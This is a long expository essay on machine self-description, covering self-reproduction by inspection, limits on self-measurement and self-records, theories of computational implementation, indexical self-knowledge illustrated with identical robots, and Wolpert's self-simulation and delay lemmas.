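A machine built without a description of itself might obtain one by scanning its own body. Von Neumann considered this method but saw two difficulties. The machine's parts connect in all directions, so it is hard to keep track of which ones it has scanned. More seriously, reading a cell means stimulating it and observing the reaction. A cell on the tape reacts without affecting its neighbours, but a cell in an active machine may pass the stimulus on and change regions it has not yet scanned. Von Neumann also suspected that copying a machine without a description would lead to a logical contradiction, similar to the paradoxes that arise when a definition refers to a list of all definitions.

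In the 1970s Laing designed machines that reproduce by inspecting themselves, which shows that reproduction by self-inspection is not self-contradictory. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes one design, in which the machine is a string of components. One component first builds several helpers, including an analyser that moves over the original machine and identifies its components one by one. Other helpers use the results to produce a description of the whole original machine. The machine then destroys the helpers, builds a copy of itself from the description, and destroys the description.

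Freitas and Gilbreath mention the objection that the inspecting part cannot inspect itself, so the description must always have a gap. They reply that a machine could have several inspecting parts that inspect one another. Laing's design avoids the gap by making the analyser a temporary addition, built by a component of the original machine. A description of the original therefore includes everything needed to make another analyser.

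Laing also considered pairs of machines. Freitas and Merkle describe one scheme in which an active machine reads an identical passive one twice and builds one active and one passive machine from the results. In another, a machine builds a duplicate of itself without the component that directed the building. The original machine then reads the incomplete duplicate, infers the missing component, and adds it. The second half of a quine reconstructs the first half by a similar inference.

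A machine can also store the description outside itself. In Case's illustration, which Freitas and Merkle quote, a transparent robot looks at itself in a mirror, writes what it sees on a blackboard, and builds a copy from these notes. The blackboard can be as large as necessary, so the robot's memory does not limit the length of the description.

Unlike a built-in description, one obtained by inspection includes changes to the machine since its construction. If someone has replaced a component, the new component appears in the description and in the copy. Suthakorn and Chirikjian have demonstrated the method with a simple transistor circuit made with LEGO. The circuit takes in information about its own layout and then directs a robot to build a replica, without storing any instructions for its own assembly. But the inspector needs access to every part, and Friedman doubts that any sensors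 could reach the parts of a machine that has something like 10^23 of them, separately placed and mostly deep inside.

### When reading changes what is read

An inspector that alters what it reads can sometimes reverse the change. In a modified version of von Neumann's grid, an inspecting arm would have to push into the machine and change the cells in its path, but it could then send signals to restore them if it had recorded their earlier states. The machine does not need to reverse a predictable change. If reading a bit always flips it, the machine can record the opposite of what it read, which is the bit's present value.

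A machine is harder to inspect if it keeps changing during the inspection. Suppose two bits always have opposite values and swap them every second. An analyser reads the first bit when it is 0. One second later it reads the second bit, which is now also 0. The description has two 0s, although the machine was never in that state. Each reading was correct, but they were taken at different moments. Laing's method therefore works best on a machine that can stay still while the analyser moves over it.

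Making a record sometimes changes the thing it describes. Suppose a lamp is wired to turn on when a machine's record of it reads "off", and to turn off when the record reads "on". The record then cannot be correct, however carefully the machine inspects the lamp.

Svozil (2016), in *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation*, tries to derive a general limit from disturbances of this kind. Let δ be a function that changes every measurement outcome, so that δ(o) never equals o. Let g(m, n) be the outcome when the system applies measurement n to measurement m, and define u(m) = δ(g(m, m)). If u were an available measurement, say measurement k, then u(k) would equal g(k, k). But u(k) is defined as δ(g(k, k)), which differs from g(k, k), so u is not an available measurement.

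This is the diagonal argument that Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. It proves that at least one conceivable self-measurement is always missing. But it does not show that disturbance is the reason, because a suitable δ exists whenever there are at least two possible outcomes, even if measuring disturbs nothing. Svozil's physical comparison is more informative: in classical physics, a very light probe attached to a very heavy object disturbs it as little as one likes, but in quantum physics, measuring involves exchanging at least one quantum, so no improvement in the probe can reduce the disturbance below a minimum.

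### The program and the full state

A record of a system's full state can be much larger than a description of its program. If a computer with 16 gigabytes of working memory runs a 10-megabyte program, an exact copy of the program fills less than a thousandth of that memory. An exact record of the full state would have to cover all 16 gigabytes, plus wherever the record itself is stored. When a laptop hibernates, it saves its working memory to a file on disk, but that file does not describe the disk. Similarly, von Neumann's tape describes the body in its starting state but not the tape itself.

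Svozil infers from the recursion theorem that any deterministic system capable of universal computation can contain a complete theory of itself. Such a theory fully describes the system's rules, but not the current contents of its memory.

*Embedded World-Models*, part of a series by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), claims that "an agent can't fit inside its own head." An agent that is part of its environment and models that environment in every detail must also model itself in every detail, so its model of itself would have to be as big as the whole agent.

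A program can obtain its own complete text, and von Neumann's self-reproducing machine contains a complete description of its body. Whether an agent can contain a complete description of its full state depends on how freely its parts can vary.

### A 16-bit machine with an 8-bit record

A machine might have a wired-in program and 16 bits of memory, with eight bits used as a record of the machine's full state and the other eight as working memory. The machine has 2^16 = 65,536 possible states, but the record has only 2^8 = 256 possible values. A fixed code assigns one full state to each value of the record, and the record is correct when the machine is in the assigned state.

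Each value stands for only one state, so whichever code we choose, the record can be correct in at most 256 of the 65,536 states.

Still, the record can be exactly right in some states. Suppose that, under the code, each record value means that the working memory has the same contents as the record. The record 01100101 then stands for the full state 01100101 01100101, which includes the record itself. This does not cause a regress, because the two halves are identical and eight bits specify both. The machine can enter such a state at any time by copying its working memory into the record. If the program then adds 1 to the working memory, the record is wrong until the machine makes another copy.

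The wiring could also force both halves to change together. The record would then always be correct, but the machine would use only 256 of its 65,536 states, so it would in effect be an 8-bit machine with a duplicate memory.

If a system can be in K different states and keeps its record in a part with m bits, the record can be exact in all of those states only if K is at most 2^m. An exact record must also determine the state of everything else in the system, because if any other bit could change while the record stayed the same, two different full states would share a record that is wrong in at least one of them.

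Compression does not get around this rule. It can give very short descriptions of regular states, such as a memory full of zeros, but most states have no such regularity. There are fewer than 2^(n−k) bit strings shorter than n − k bits, so fewer than one in 2^k of the n-bit states can have a description that saves more than k bits. For example, fewer than one state in a thousand can be shortened by more than 10 bits.

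MIRI concedes that an agent smaller than the world might still have an exactly correct model of it, consisting of the laws of physics and the initial conditions. In a deterministic world, these and the number of steps taken so far determine the present state, including the agent's own. But the agent has to store the number of steps. Distinguishing a thousand successive states takes 10 bits, so K is still at most 2^m. The agent would also need time to compute the present state from the initial one, and the state would change in the meantime.

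Self-similar structures can contain complete copies of themselves, but only if they are infinite or repetitive. Suppose an endless row of cells is numbered from 1, and cell 2 always has the same contents as cell 1, cell 4 the same as cell 2, cell 6 the same as cell 3, and so on. The even-numbered cells, read in order, are an exact copy of the entire row, while the odd-numbered cells can contain anything. A finite row cannot contain a copy of itself in this way. A picture that contains a smaller copy of itself has the same structure, but in print the nested copies end when they reach the size of a dot of ink.

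MIRI's claim is correct only if it means that a finite agent cannot at all times have an exact record of its full state in one part of itself if the rest of the agent can vary independently of that record. The agent can still have a complete description of its program, an approximate model of its state, or a record of its state that is exact at certain moments.

### Observers inside the systems they observe

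The machine's record is a simple observer, and a corresponding theorem applies to observers in general. Breuer (1995), in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, proved that an observer cannot distinguish all the present states of a system that contains it. The theorem covers classical and quantum systems, whether they evolve deterministically or at random.

Mayburov (2002), in *Quantum Measurement Problem and Systems Selfdescription in Operators Algebras Formalism*, explains why an observer that is part of a system cannot distinguish all of the system's states. Every state of the whole system includes a state of the observer, and whatever the observer has found out is part of that observer state. The observer has fewer degrees of freedom than the whole system, meaning that fewer independent quantities are needed to specify its state, so some different states of the whole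 system include the same observer state. The observer has the same findings in each of these states and cannot tell which one the system is in.

The theorem therefore assumes that the observer's findings are part of its physical state, and that the observer is in the same state in at least two different states of the whole system. The 16-bit machine satisfies both assumptions if its halves can vary independently. If the wiring keeps the halves equal, the second assumption fails, and each state the machine can still be in has a different record.

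Quantum systems have a further kind of information that the observer misses. Suppose that an observer measures a particle and that the two end up in the joint state

a₁|s₁⟩|O₁⟩ + a₂|s₂⟩|O₂⟩

where s₁ and s₂ are two distinguishable states of the particle, and O₁ and O₂ are the observer's states after the two possible results. Changing the plus sign to a minus sign gives a different joint state. On the standard way of calculating the state of a part from the state of the whole, which Breuer uses, the observer's part is the same in both. An outside observer could in principle detect the difference by measuring the particle and the first observer together. Breuer accordingly derives a corollary that observers cannot measure certain quantum correlations (EPR correlations) between themselves and other systems.

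Aerts (2018), in *Undecidable classical properties of observers*, reaches a similar conclusion by a diagonal argument. Aerts treats an observation as a function o(s, m) whose value is "yes" or "no", where s is the state of the observed system and m is the state of the observer. An observer in state m observes a property perfectly if the answer is correct for every s. When an observer observes itself, s and m are the same state. Aerts also assumes that for each state testing for a property, the observer has an inverse state that gives the opposite answers.

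Let a be a property that the observer definitely has or lacks, and let p be the property of observing a perfectly. Suppose the observer can also observe p perfectly, and consider the inverse of the state that does so. In this inverse state the answer is "no", meaning the observer does not observe perfectly. If this answer is correct, the observation was perfect, and the answer should have been "yes". Aerts concludes that the observer cannot observe p perfectly. So every observer has at least one property, either a or p, that it cannot perfectly observe in itself, and no observer can perfectly observe its own state. A second observer could check the first, but would have the same problem with its own state.

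This proof depends on more questionable assumptions than Breuer's. It requires the observer to be right in every state, yet it also requires some of those states to give reversed answers. Aerts includes these inverse states because an observation is meaningless if the answer would have been the same without the property. That requirement is sensible, but a simple indicator can meet it without having an inverse state. Suppose the 16-bit machine is wired so that one bit of the record always equals one bit of the working memory. The record bit would be different if the memory bit were different, but the machine has no setting that reverses the record bit. Aerts's theorem does not apply to this indicator. Breuer's theorem permits it, because that theorem rules out only the ability to distinguish every state of the whole.

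Neither theorem depends on Turing-computability. Breuer's argument compares the states of a part with the states of the whole, and Aerts's function o can be any function, computable or not. The two theorems therefore do not need the premises that the halting theorem needs to apply to a physical system, such as computable evolution and unlimited memory. Breuer's limit applies to a machine with 16 bits, and it would also apply to an observer that contained a device for solving the halting problem. Such a device would let the observer compute more, but the observer would still have to store the results in its own state.

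## What makes a stored description refer to the machine that holds it

The recursion theorem guarantees only that a string is the index of an abstract program. For the string to describe a particular physical machine, the machine has to run that program, and the string has to stay correct when the machine changes. To act on the description, the machine must also treat it as being about itself rather than about another machine that fits it equally well.

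### Putnam's argument that a rock runs every program

A physical system implements an abstract program when it runs that program. In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary object implements every finite automaton without inputs, so we learn almost nothing about an object from the fact that it implements one. If Putnam was right, anyone could carve the rules of any such automaton into a rock, and the rock would then hold a true description of itself.

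Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, explains Putnam's argument using a rock between 12:00 and 12:07 and an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B. Light and gravity from the rock's surroundings keep changing it slightly, so Putnam assumes that it is never in exactly the same total physical state twice. Let s₁ be the set of physical states that the rock passes through in the first minute, s₂ the set for the second minute, and so on up to s₇. The rock counts as being in state A whenever its physical state belongs to s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇, and in state B whenever it belongs to s₂, s₄ or s₆. Under this mapping, the rock goes through the sequence ABABABA, as the automaton does. The same method works for any other automaton without inputs, because one can work out which state the automaton is in at each minute and assign the rock's states to match.

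Chalmers objects that Putnam's mapping covers only what happened to occur. Sets like "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇" also look artificial, but he does not rest his reply on this, because there seems to be no objective test of which physical states are natural. On Chalmers's definition, a system implements an automaton if there is a mapping f from physical states to formal states such that, for every rule P → Q of the automaton, whenever the system is in a physical state p with f(p) = P, this causes it to go into a state q with f(q) = Q. This has to hold however the system came to be in p. A gust of wind at 12:03 might have put the rock into a state outside all seven sets, so its step from A to B was not reliable. The automaton may also have rules that this run never uses, such as C → D, and Putnam's mapping gives the rock no states that count as C or D. The rock matches only a trace of the automaton,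 meaning the states the automaton goes through on one run.

Chalmers then repairs both faults by adding a clock and a dial to the rock. The clock is a part that goes through a long sequence of states whatever happens around it, and the dial is a part that stays wherever someone sets it. With the dial at 1, the clock readings stand for the states that the automaton visits on the actual run. With the dial at 2, they stand for the run that would start from some state not yet covered, and so on until every state is covered. The condition now holds for every rule, provided that the clock never runs out of new states. So any object with such a clock and dial implements every automaton without inputs. Chalmers takes this to show that these automata have too little structure to matter, since each state has only one possible successor.

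The problem remains when an automaton takes inputs, even though inputs allow its runs to branch. A system that keeps a list of all its inputs is in a different physical state after each different history, so we can again map each physical state to the state the automaton would have reached. Only the outputs have to be right. For example, suppose one program always outputs 0, and another tests whether its input is prime and then outputs 0 either way. A device that always prints 0 implements both programs if it also has a dial and a list of its inputs. Chalmers finds this counterintuitive but accepts it for automata of this kind.

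### Programs whose states have parts

The remedy is to use what Chalmers calls a combinatorial-state automaton. Each of its states is a list of components, like the squares of a tape or the bits of a memory, and its rules give the next value of each component. To implement one, a system needs a separate physical region for each component, and the rules must hold for every combination of values. With three one-bit components, for instance, there are eight combinations, and each must lead to the correct successor.

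Record-keeping does not pass this test in any object of realistic size. Suppose a system has three regions, and each keeps a history of its own contents. The next value of the program's first component will usually depend on the other two components, but the first region has no record of them. If every region instead records the contents of all three, a suitable mapping exists, but the regions triple in size at every step. After 100 steps they are about 5 × 10^47 times their original size. A real object can therefore implement a complex program only if its parts affect one another as the program specifies. This excludes the carved rock and the wall that, according to the philosopher John Searle, runs the WordStar word processor under the right interpretation.

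On Chalmers's account, the ever-growing system still counts as an implementation, although it is only a huge record of its own past. Chalmers suggests requiring a uniform mechanism behind each rule, but does not work out what "uniform" means. Requiring separate regions may also be too strict for ordinary computers. An operating system with virtual memory moves a program's data, so one component may occupy different physical locations at different times. One could say that the computer implements a more complicated automaton that tracks the locations, and that this automaton is related purely mathematically to the original program.

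*Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop 2002) disputes the appeal to what would have happened. It defends a weaker version of Putnam's claim, that over a finite period every open system implements the trace of an automaton as it executes a program. Bishop is arguing against the idea that computation explains minds, and in that debate it is fair to ask why transitions that never happen should affect what a system experiences. The question is easier to answer for self-descriptions, because a program's text specifies what happens on inputs that never arrive as well as on those that do. A machine can therefore match one run without fitting the text.

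Even on a strict account, one machine can implement several programs. For example, an electronic gate may output a high voltage only when both input voltages are high. If high voltage stands for 1, the gate computes AND. If high voltage stands for 0, the same gate computes OR, because its output is 0 only when both inputs are 0. Chalmers accepts that observers can choose between such descriptions, but holds that each is objectively true or false of the system. Shagrir argues that the available theories of implementation allow a single system to implement different complex automata at once. A stored text therefore describes a machine only together with a rule about which physical states stand for which symbols, just as an index names a program only under a coding.

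### When the machine changes

Suppose a controller switches a heater off at 20 degrees and holds a complete listing of its own program. It stores the number 20 as 00010100. A stray particle flips one bit, which changes the number to 00011100, or 28. The controller now runs a different program, but the listing still describes the old one. This is consistent with the recursion theorem, because the old program can still produce its own text even though this machine no longer runs it.

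If the particle hits the listing instead, the controller works as before, but the listing is wrong. If it hits the latest temperature reading, the listing is still correct because it covers only the program, but a record of the full state would now contain an error. The controller can compare the listing with the running code to find out whether they differ, but not which one has changed. A third copy allows a majority vote, which gives the right answer as long as no two copies have errors in the same place.

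Comparing the code with the listing does not reveal a fault in the processor. Suppose a broken wire makes the processor treat the bit worth 4 as 0 in every number. The code and the listing still match bit for bit, and both contain the number 20, but the heater now goes off at 16 degrees. The listing correctly describes the program a working processor would run, but this machine no longer implements that program. Someone could find the fault by feeding in a reading of 18 and watching the heater, though such a test covers only the inputs the tester tries.

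A device can also store an accurate listing of a program that it does not run. Suppose an electricity meter stores a clean copy of the approved program but runs another one, which overcharges. When an inspector asks for the meter's code, the running program reads out the clean copy. The inspector could ask for a checksum, a short number calculated from the whole text, and include a fresh random number in the calculation so that nobody could have prepared the answer. The running program can calculate this from the clean copy too, because another program with the same text and enough memory can compute whatever the approved program can compute from its own text. The answers alone therefore cannot show which program produced them.

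### Using response time as evidence

Software-based attestation is a method for checking a device's code that relies on how quickly the device answers. A separate computer, the verifier, sends the device a random number. A routine on the device then reads the device's memory in an order that depends on this number and combines the contents into a checksum. The verifier has a record of what the memory should contain, so it can calculate the correct checksum, and it accepts the answer only if it matches and arrives in time. A device with altered code can still produce the correct checksum from a copy of the original code, but it has to do extra work to read from that copy instead. If nobody can make the routine run faster, the extra work delays the answer.

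For example, suppose a processor performs 100 million steps per second and the routine makes 10 million reads at 20 steps each. The approved device answers in 2 seconds. If using the clean copy adds two steps per read, the altered device takes 2.2 seconds, and the verifier can catch it by rejecting any answer that takes longer than 2.1 seconds. In this test the two devices differ only in running time, which the recursion theorem does not address.

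The method's security depends on assumptions about the hardware. The verifier must know the speed of the processor, because one that is 10 percent faster than expected would exactly make up the delay in this example. The device must do the calculation without help from a faster computer, and delays on the connection must be small compared with the 0.2 seconds that separate the two answers. It is also hard to prove that no faster version of the routine exists. Some devices instead contain a protected chip that measures the code before it runs, which replaces the assumptions about timing with assumptions about the chip. In either case, the result applies only to the moment of the check, because someone could change the code afterwards.

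A device gains much less from running the test on itself. Self-checks can find accidental errors such as flipped bits, but if someone has replaced the program, the new program controls both the comparison and the reported result.

### The messy shopper and the two gods

A person can have correct information about themselves without realising that it is about them. In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, Perry (1979) describes following a trail of sugar around a supermarket in search of the shopper with the torn sack. The trail grew thicker with every lap, until he realised that the torn sack was in his own cart. He had correctly believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped only when he came to believe "I am making a mess".

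Perry argues that no name or description can replace the word "I" in this explanation. "John Perry is making a mess" explains why Perry stopped only if Perry also believed "I am John Perry". Replacing "I" with "he" does not work either, because Perry could have seen the messy shopper in a mirror, failed to recognise himself, truly thought "He is making a mess", and walked faster to catch up. Beliefs about who, where or when one is are indexical beliefs. Perry's solution is to distinguish what people believe from the state they are in when they believe it. Everyone who is ready to say "I am making a mess" is in the same kind of state, which leads each of them to check their own cart, but each believes something about a different person.

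Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, imagines two gods who live in the same world and know everything that is true of it. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is. Lewis treats a proposition as the set of possible worlds in which it is true. The gods know which world they inhabit, so they have no more propositions to learn. Lewis concludes that the knowledge they lack consists in ascribing a property to oneself, such as living on the tallest mountain. The gods' knowledge is like an accurate map that does not mark its own location, and so does not show its readers where they are.

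### Two identical robots

The same difficulty can arise for machines that have complete descriptions of themselves. Two robots of the same model run the same program, and each stores the correct source code and a correct floor plan. The plan shows one robot in the north room and one in the south room. The rooms look alike from inside, but the charger is through the left door of the north room and the right door of the south room. Both batteries are low. Knowing which robot it is can simply mean that a robot can choose the correct door without luck.

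If the robots are deterministic, start in the same state and receive the same camera images, they will go through the same states and choose the same door, so one of them will be wrong. Installing a better program in both would not help, because the source code describes both robots equally well, and anything the program works out from the code and the plan will be the same in both. Even a device that solved the halting problem would not help, since it would give both robots the same answers.

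Adding names to the plan does not help either. If the plan shows Ada in the north room and Ben in the south room, neither robot can determine from the plan whether it is Ada or Ben. Lewis replies similarly to philosophers who think the gods' ignorance is about which individual lives on which mountain. A god could know this too and still not know which individual he is.

The robots need an input that depends on the room. A sign on the wall would be enough, or a robot could try the left door and see what is behind it. Lewis makes this point with another of Perry's characters, Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac lost in the Stanford library who reads a biography of himself and a detailed account of the library. Lingens can work out where he is only by combining what he reads with what he sees around him.

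A random input, such as the result of a coin toss, is not enough by itself, because it does not depend on the room. But if the plan showed live positions and a coin toss led only one robot to move, that robot could observe which dot on the plan moved when it turned its own wheels.

Müller (2024) points out in *Algorithmic idealism* that "Where am I?" can be rephrased as a question about the location of a person with a certain name and ID number, which facts about the world can answer. In terms Müller takes from Adlam, beliefs that can be settled this way are only superficially self-locating, not purely self-locating. A file that lists both robots' serial numbers, however, doesn't tell either robot which one it is if both hold the same file. Each robot must find its number in a place where the other has a different one, and the program must treat the number there as belonging to the robot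 running it. The two robots are then no longer exact copies. In theories of agents that learn about a world they are part of, an assumption that links the agent's inputs to something in its model of the world is called a bridge hypothesis.

### Whether indexical belief is a separate kind of knowledge

Some philosophers deny that these cases reveal anything special. Stokke separates two claims they attack. Essentialism is the claim that nobody can act intentionally without first-person thoughts, and exceptionalism is the claim that such thoughts require a departure from orthodox theories of belief.

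In *Action Without the First Person Perspective*, Cappelen and Dever (2017) argue against essentialism with the example of François, who is about to be shot. François believes that François is about to be shot and that François will be safe if François ducks under the table, and he wants François not to be shot. They claim that these beliefs and this desire can fully explain why he ducks, without the belief "I am François". In one of their models, an agent forms many intentions about the world but acts only on those that match an action it can perform. Ruth Millikan has a related idea that people have an "active self-name", a mental name for the person whose body they know how to move.

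The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scepticism About Essential Indexicality & Agency* (2024) collects the replies. Suppose that François ducks, while Anaïs, who has the same beliefs and wishes about François as he does, runs for help. Cappelen and Dever would explain the difference by saying that only François can perform the action "François ducks". Stephan Torre answers that Anaïs might have a magical power to make François duck without being aware of it, and would then presumably not use it. An agent's ability to do something does not explain why the agent does it unless the agent also believes that the action is available.

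The example of the two robots suggests that each side is partly right. A robot's wiring carries its motor commands to its own wheels, and it needs no belief about itself for that. But the wiring does not determine which door to take, since both robots can turn left or right. An engineer could wire the northern robot to turn left whenever its battery is low, and it would reach the charger without any belief about its location. But that wiring would depend on the robot's location just as a belief would, and it would lead the robot to the wrong door if someone moved it to the south room.

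Wiring helps even less with time, because no fixed connection can pick out the present moment as time passes. In another of Perry's examples, a professor believes all morning that a meeting starts at noon, but gets up only on realising that it starts now. A robot with a correct timetable likewise needs a clock. Morgan (2023) holds that agents need thoughts about the present in order to act, even if they do not need thoughts about themselves.

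Opponents of exceptionalism argue that the examples are instances of an older puzzle of Gottlob Frege's. Someone can believe that Hesperus is bright without believing that Phosphorus is bright, although both are names for Venus. Ninan's *What is the Problem of De Se Attitudes?* quotes Cappelen and Dever's version of the supermarket story, in which a shopper looks for Clark Kent to tell him that he is making a mess, and keeps walking past Superman. When the shopper learns that they are the same man, he tells Superman to clean up. Here too a new belief explains a change in behavior, but the belief is about someone else. Opponents can also say that, in the example of the gods, "I am on the tallest mountain" expresses a further true proposition, which the god who lives there does not know. The example would then count against Lewis's definition of propositions as sets of worlds, not against the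 view that all knowledge is knowledge of propositions. Magidor calls exceptionalism "the myth of the de se", where "de se" means "about oneself".

Torre and Weber (2019), in *De Se Puzzles and Frege Puzzles*, reply that objective information alone can resolve Frege's cases but not the indexical ones. A stargazer can learn from a book that Hesperus is Phosphorus. The robots already share a complete description, and copying another sentence into both memories would leave them in the same position. The sentence "The robot receiving these images is in the north room" is true in one robot and false in the other because "these" is an indexical, so a denier cannot cite it as an ordinary fact that each robot lacks. The deniers may still be right that the missing information is a proposition of some kind, but it is not in the description that the robots share.

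Ninan agrees with the deniers that the famous examples look like Frege's puzzle, but finds a different problem. Philosophers usually expect the content of a belief to explain what the believer does and to determine whether two believers agree. If both robots came to believe "I am in the north room", both would turn left, but they would not agree about where anything is, and only one would be right. If both believed "Ada is in the north room", they would agree, but Ada would need to turn left and Ben right. In Ninan's view, no single kind of content can explain both action and agreement for first-person beliefs.

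## How long a system takes to simulate itself

If a computer has a correct description of its own program and its surroundings, and treats that description as being about itself, it can try to calculate its own future. Wolpert (2025), in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, proved that a computer can calculate the exact state of a universe that contains it, but finishes only after the moment it is calculating has passed. The calculation ends even though it has to include the computer doing the calculating.

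### The self-simulation lemma

As before, g(t, w, n) is the state of Wolpert's universe after t steps if its environment starts in state w and its computer in state n. The universe is deterministic, and the environment has finitely many possible states. The computer's state consists of the string in its memory, which can grow without limit, and a few internal variables, such as the position of its reading head. A simulation outputs a single string, ⟨w_t, n_t⟩, which encodes the states of the environment and the computer at step t. When the output is complete, the computer must stop with only that string in its memory, and the string must stay there.

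The lemma assumes the physical Church-Turing thesis, so that g is computable, and the "pristine" reverse thesis, in which the computer starts with the program and the environment with the input. (Since the environment is finite, this can cover only inputs that fit into it, but the lemma needs no others.)

Fix a time t, and let f(e, w) = g(t, w, e). This is the state of the whole universe at step t if its computer starts with program e. Since f is computable, the recursion theorem supplies a program e such that for all w

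run(e, w) = g(t, w, e)

Because g always has a value, e always halts. If e is loaded into the computer, then by the pristine reverse thesis the memory will eventually contain run(e, w). This equals g(t, w, e), the state at step t of the universe that started with e in its computer. So for each t there is a program that outputs the state of the whole universe at step t, including the state of the computer running it.

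The same e works for every starting state of the environment, and another program can compute e from t and g. But t is part of e's text, so a different t requires a different program, and a universe that starts with a different program has a different history. One therefore can't ask an already running computer arbitrary questions about the future.

*Do we live in a [quantum] simulation?* (2022) treats nested simulations as an obstacle to simulating a universe from within, since the simulated inhabitants would run a simulation too, and so on. The lemma shows that this regress is not an obstacle. For example, suppose e simulates the universe one step at a time, needs ten real steps for each simulated step, and has t = 1,000 as its target. It finishes at about step 10,000. In the state it outputs, the simulated computer has run for only 1,000 steps, so its own simulation has reached step 100.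 The simulation inside that one has reached step 10, and the next, which is the last, has reached step 1. If set-up took as long as in Jones's experiments, where it took at least 20,000 steps, there would be no nested simulation, because at step 1,000 the simulated computer would still be assembling its own text.

Wolpert describes an infinite series of nested copies of the people who run the program. For a fixed t the series is finite, because the memory contains only finitely many bits at step t. Wolpert also uses the lemma against the physicist Sean Carroll's argument that each level of simulation must be computationally weaker than the one above, so there must be a deepest level. If a universe simulates itself, both levels can run the same programs, given unlimited time. But each level is slower than the one above it, so if the top level can perform only finitely many operations, as is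 probably true of the actual universe, there is still a deepest level.

### Why the output comes late

Suppose that the output for step t were complete at step t or earlier. It has to stay in the memory, so it would still be there at step t. The memory at that step would then be identical to the output:

n_t = ⟨w_t, n_t⟩

The string on the right encodes both n_t and the state of the environment, so it is longer than n_t. Finite strings of different lengths cannot be equal, so the output can only be complete after t.

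This is Wolpert's delay lemma. Its proof requires that adding the environment always makes the encoding longer, but Wolpert states only that doing so never makes the encoding shorter. The weaker condition allows exceptions. For example, Cantor's numbering of pairs, ⟨a, b⟩ = (a + b)(a + b + 1)/2 + b, gives the pair (0, 0) the number 0, so if the environment and the memory were both in state 0, the memory would already encode the whole universe. An encoding that uses at least one extra bit for the environment has no such exceptions.

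The proof compares lengths, so a faster computer doesn't help. The equation has no finite solution because n_t appears on both sides, but a later memory can contain an earlier one. In *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems*, Abramsky, Banzhaf and colleagues (2025) make the general point that paradoxes of self-reference become processes when they unfold over time.

The proof also depends on the rule that the output stays in the memory. Suppose the environment is a four-bit counter that starts at 0011 (the number 3), goes up by one at each step, and returns to 0000 after 1111. At step 20 the computer could write a description of step 100, in which the counter reads 0111 and the memory is blank, and then erase its memory before step 100. The description would be exact and complete, and it would be ready before step 100. But if the universe also contained an observer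 who copied the description onto paper and kept it, the paper would be part of the environment at step 100, and the description would have to include it. The lemma excludes a fully written-out description of the universe that exists inside the universe at the moment it describes. The same limit on space prevents a machine from always having an exact record of its full state, and Wolpert's rule that outputs stay in place turns that limit into a delay.

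From the start, the computer can store a shorter description of the state at step t, consisting of the target t, the program e and the starting state w. Together these determine the state, but the computer still has to calculate it.

### Waiting and then reconstructing the past

Wolpert describes several computers that satisfy the definition of self-simulation by "cheating". The crudest has a blank memory and does nothing until step t, when it copies the state of the environment. Because its memory was blank at step t, it has nothing else to record. Shielding the computer from the environment after some early step prevents this.

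A shielded computer can still cheat in a milder way, by keeping its old tape contents as a record instead of simulating itself. It reads the environment's starting state, w₀, and then only counts until step t. Its tape then holds (t, w₀, t), which is the target, the starting state and the counter. The computer leaves these entries unchanged and adds r, its internal state at step t, and w_t, the environment's state at step t, which it calculates from w₀. The result, (t, w₀, t, r, w_t), exactly describes the universe at step t, because the first three entries are what the tape held at that step and the other two are the states of the computer and the environment.

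In the nested version, the computer keeps writing instead of waiting. It repeatedly adds the state the environment was in when the previous addition ended, and each addition completes the description of another past state. With the four-bit counter, for example, suppose the computer starts with a copy of 0011 and can write one bit per step. For simplicity, we ignore its internal variables and the effort of calculating each bit.

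| Step | Environment | Tape | Past state that the tape describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0011 | 0011 | none |
| 4 | 0111 | 0011 0011 | step 0 |
| 8 | 1011 | 0011 0011 0111 | step 4 |
| 12 | 1111 | 0011 0011 0111 1011 | step 8 |
| 16 | 0011 | 0011 0011 0111 1011 1111 | step 12 |

At step 12, for example, the first twelve bits on the tape match the tape's contents at step 8, and the last four match the environment's contents at step 8. The delay is always four steps, however long the tape gets. The tape never describes most states. At step 6, the tape contained 0011 0011 01 and the environment contained 1001. The tape never begins with these fourteen bits, because after the first ten the computer wrote 11 where the description would need 10.

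The short delay depends on letting old contents serve as their own record. If the computer had to write each description into fresh cells, as an ordinary program does when it saves a file, it would have to copy its whole memory every time. It would finish describing its state at step 0 by step 8, its state at step 8 by step 24, its state at step 24 by step 56, and its state at step 56 by step 120. The delay doubles each time because the computer must also copy all its earlier copies.

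All these computers calculate what has already happened. Unlike a log, a shielded computer works out the environment's states without observing them, and it can even do this in advance. At step 1, our computer could work out that the counter will read 0011 at step 1,000,000, because a million is a multiple of 16. The forecast will be right as long as nothing in the environment reacts to it. The computer only has to wait until a state has occurred to calculate the full description of its own state. Since the cheating computers satisfy the definition, the self-simulation lemma doesn't by itself prove that a system can foresee what it will do.

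### Assumptions that no physical computer meets exactly

A real computer has a fixed amount of memory. With 20 bits, the computer in the table would be full at step 16 and could not describe any state after step 12. It would also need an exact law for everything that affects it and exact measurements of its surroundings, including the person who switched it on. A random disturbance to any bit, in the computer or outside it, would make the output wrong. Wolpert allows "universe" to mean a simplified part of a larger universe, such as a laptop and its surroundings, but that part must be isolated and its simplified behaviour must be deterministic.

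*Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe* (2025) uses the link between information and energy to argue that simulating our universe is nearly impossible. A different obstacle may come from the no-cloning theorem of quantum mechanics, under which no process can copy an arbitrary unknown quantum state. Wolpert leaves open whether this rules out self-simulation at the quantum level.

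Wolpert tries to show with a Newtonian example that a universe can satisfy both theses at once. Several point masses move through a vacuum under gravity. Wolpert labels each of infinitely many possible starting arrangements with a starting configuration of a universal Turing machine, and each later arrangement with the machine's next configuration. The masses never return to an earlier arrangement, so the labels don't conflict. This is very close to Putnam's argument that a rock runs every program. The computation comes entirely from the labels, and on Chalmers's stricter account the masses don't implement the machine, because they don't affect one another as its parts do. A universal Turing machine that reads its input from an otherwise inert environment is a simpler example that avoids this difficulty, since its evolution is computable and it can run every program.

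### The halting argument with a clock

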